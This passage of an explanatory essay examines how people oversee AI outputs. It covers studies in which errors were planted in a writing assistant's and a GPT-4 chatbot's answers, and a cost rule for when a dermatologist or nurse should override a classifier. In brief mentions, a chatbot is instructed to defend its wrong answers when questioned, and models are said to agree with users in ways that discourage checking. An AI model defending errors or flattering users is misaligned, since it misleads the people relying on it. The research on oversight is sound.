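People who had the model's help did significantly worse than the model alone on older defendants. On younger defendants, they did about as well as the model, but never significantly better. They were less likely to agree with the model's wrong predictions about younger defendants than about older ones. But the gap between them and the model closed mostly because the model did worse on younger defendants, as did people working alone.

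In another task, identifying people's professions from short biographies, the model was still more accurate than people on the unfamiliar cases (76.6% against 68.4%), and the teams were still less accurate than the model. A gap in the model's knowledge is therefore a reason for a person to take over only if the person does better than the model on those cases. No participants were told that the model had never been trained on defendants under 25, so the experiment doesn't show whether knowing about the gap would have helped.

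### Knowing how a writing assistant works

In *From Use to Oversight* (April 2026), Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues tested whether people check a language model's output better if they understand how it works. They asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had planted a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions. Half the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the assistant produced and filtered its suggestions.

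The longer video improved understanding. People who saw it correctly answered about 2.4 of three questions about the mechanism on average, compared with 1.2 in the other group. But their finished letters had significantly more language errors for their length. Of the suggestions they accepted, 22.6% contained a planted mistake, compared with 14.6% in the other group (p = 0.084). Picking suggestions at random would have given about 40%, so both groups avoided mistakes to some extent.

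The fuller mental model did not lead to better checking, but the evidence that it made checking worse is weaker. In the group with the longer video, 42% were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others, and participants had typed about 60% of the text themselves, so some of the extra errors in the letters may have been their own. When the researchers adjusted for native language, the groups no longer differed significantly in how many faulty suggestions they accepted relative to the length of their letters (p = 0.073). A pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite effect.

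Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant may have led people to trust it too much. A simpler explanation for the lack of improvement is that the video taught the wrong thing for this task. Knowing that a program filters the suggestions doesn't help anyone spot a misspelt word, and participants in both groups noticed the mistakes anyway. Teaching people which mistakes to expect would be a fairer test of whether understanding improves checking.

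### Answers that are partly right

Under the ideal rule, a person accepts or rejects an answer whole, but a chatbot's answer often contains many separate claims. If an answer makes ten claims and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Rejecting the whole answer would discard nine or ten good claims, and checking all ten may take longer than starting from scratch. The reader needs to know which kinds of claim to check, such as prices and opening times.

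*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that fluent, confident wording makes such errors harder to notice, and that models' tendency to agree with users discourages people from looking for them. People who are short of time or mental energy may then accept an answer without checking it.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of use. They gave 77 people a chatbot based on GPT-4 and planted plausible errors in its answers, including 11 in a summary of an article and 20 in advice for a trip to Copenhagen. For these two tasks, they measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in people's finished work. This measure accounts for partial acceptance, but someone who used nothing from the chatbot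 would get a perfect score even if their travel plan was poor.

On the travel task, people who kept many errors often copied and pasted five or six times within a minute, frequently whole paragraphs. Those who kept few did so one to three times, sometimes edited what they had pasted, and tended to read the task carefully before using the chatbot. These are correlations, and some of the patterns came from fewer than ten people. Careful people may both read more and catch more errors, so telling everyone to read the task first might not help.

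Some people hesitated, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its wrong answer. The researchers had instructed it to defend its errors, so questioning it further did not give them an independent check. None of these decision experiments used a model more capable than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so there is less to gain from catching them, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to recognise.

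### When it pays to take over

The ideal rule so far ignores the time it takes to do without the model. Adding that, and the price of a mistake, gives a more practical version:

**Take over if** (model's chance of error − person's chance of error) × price of a mistake > cost of taking over

Suppose the clinic's classifier is wrong on 40% of blurred photographs, the dermatologist on 10% and the nurse on 35%. The dermatologist or nurse would spend $10 worth of time judging each photograph. If a mistake costs $100, the dermatologist should judge the photograph herself, because doing so reduces the average cost of mistakes by $30, more than her time is worth. The nurse would reduce it by only $5, so the nurse should use the classifier's answer. If a mistake costs $1,000, both should judge the photograph themselves. On a busy afternoon, when the dermatologist's time is worth four times as much,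 or $40 per photograph, she should also accept the classifier's answer if a mistake costs $100.

The same knowledge of the classifier leads the nurse and the dermatologist to different decisions. To apply the rule, they also have to know how often they themselves are wrong, which they can't learn by reviewing the classifier's mistakes alone.
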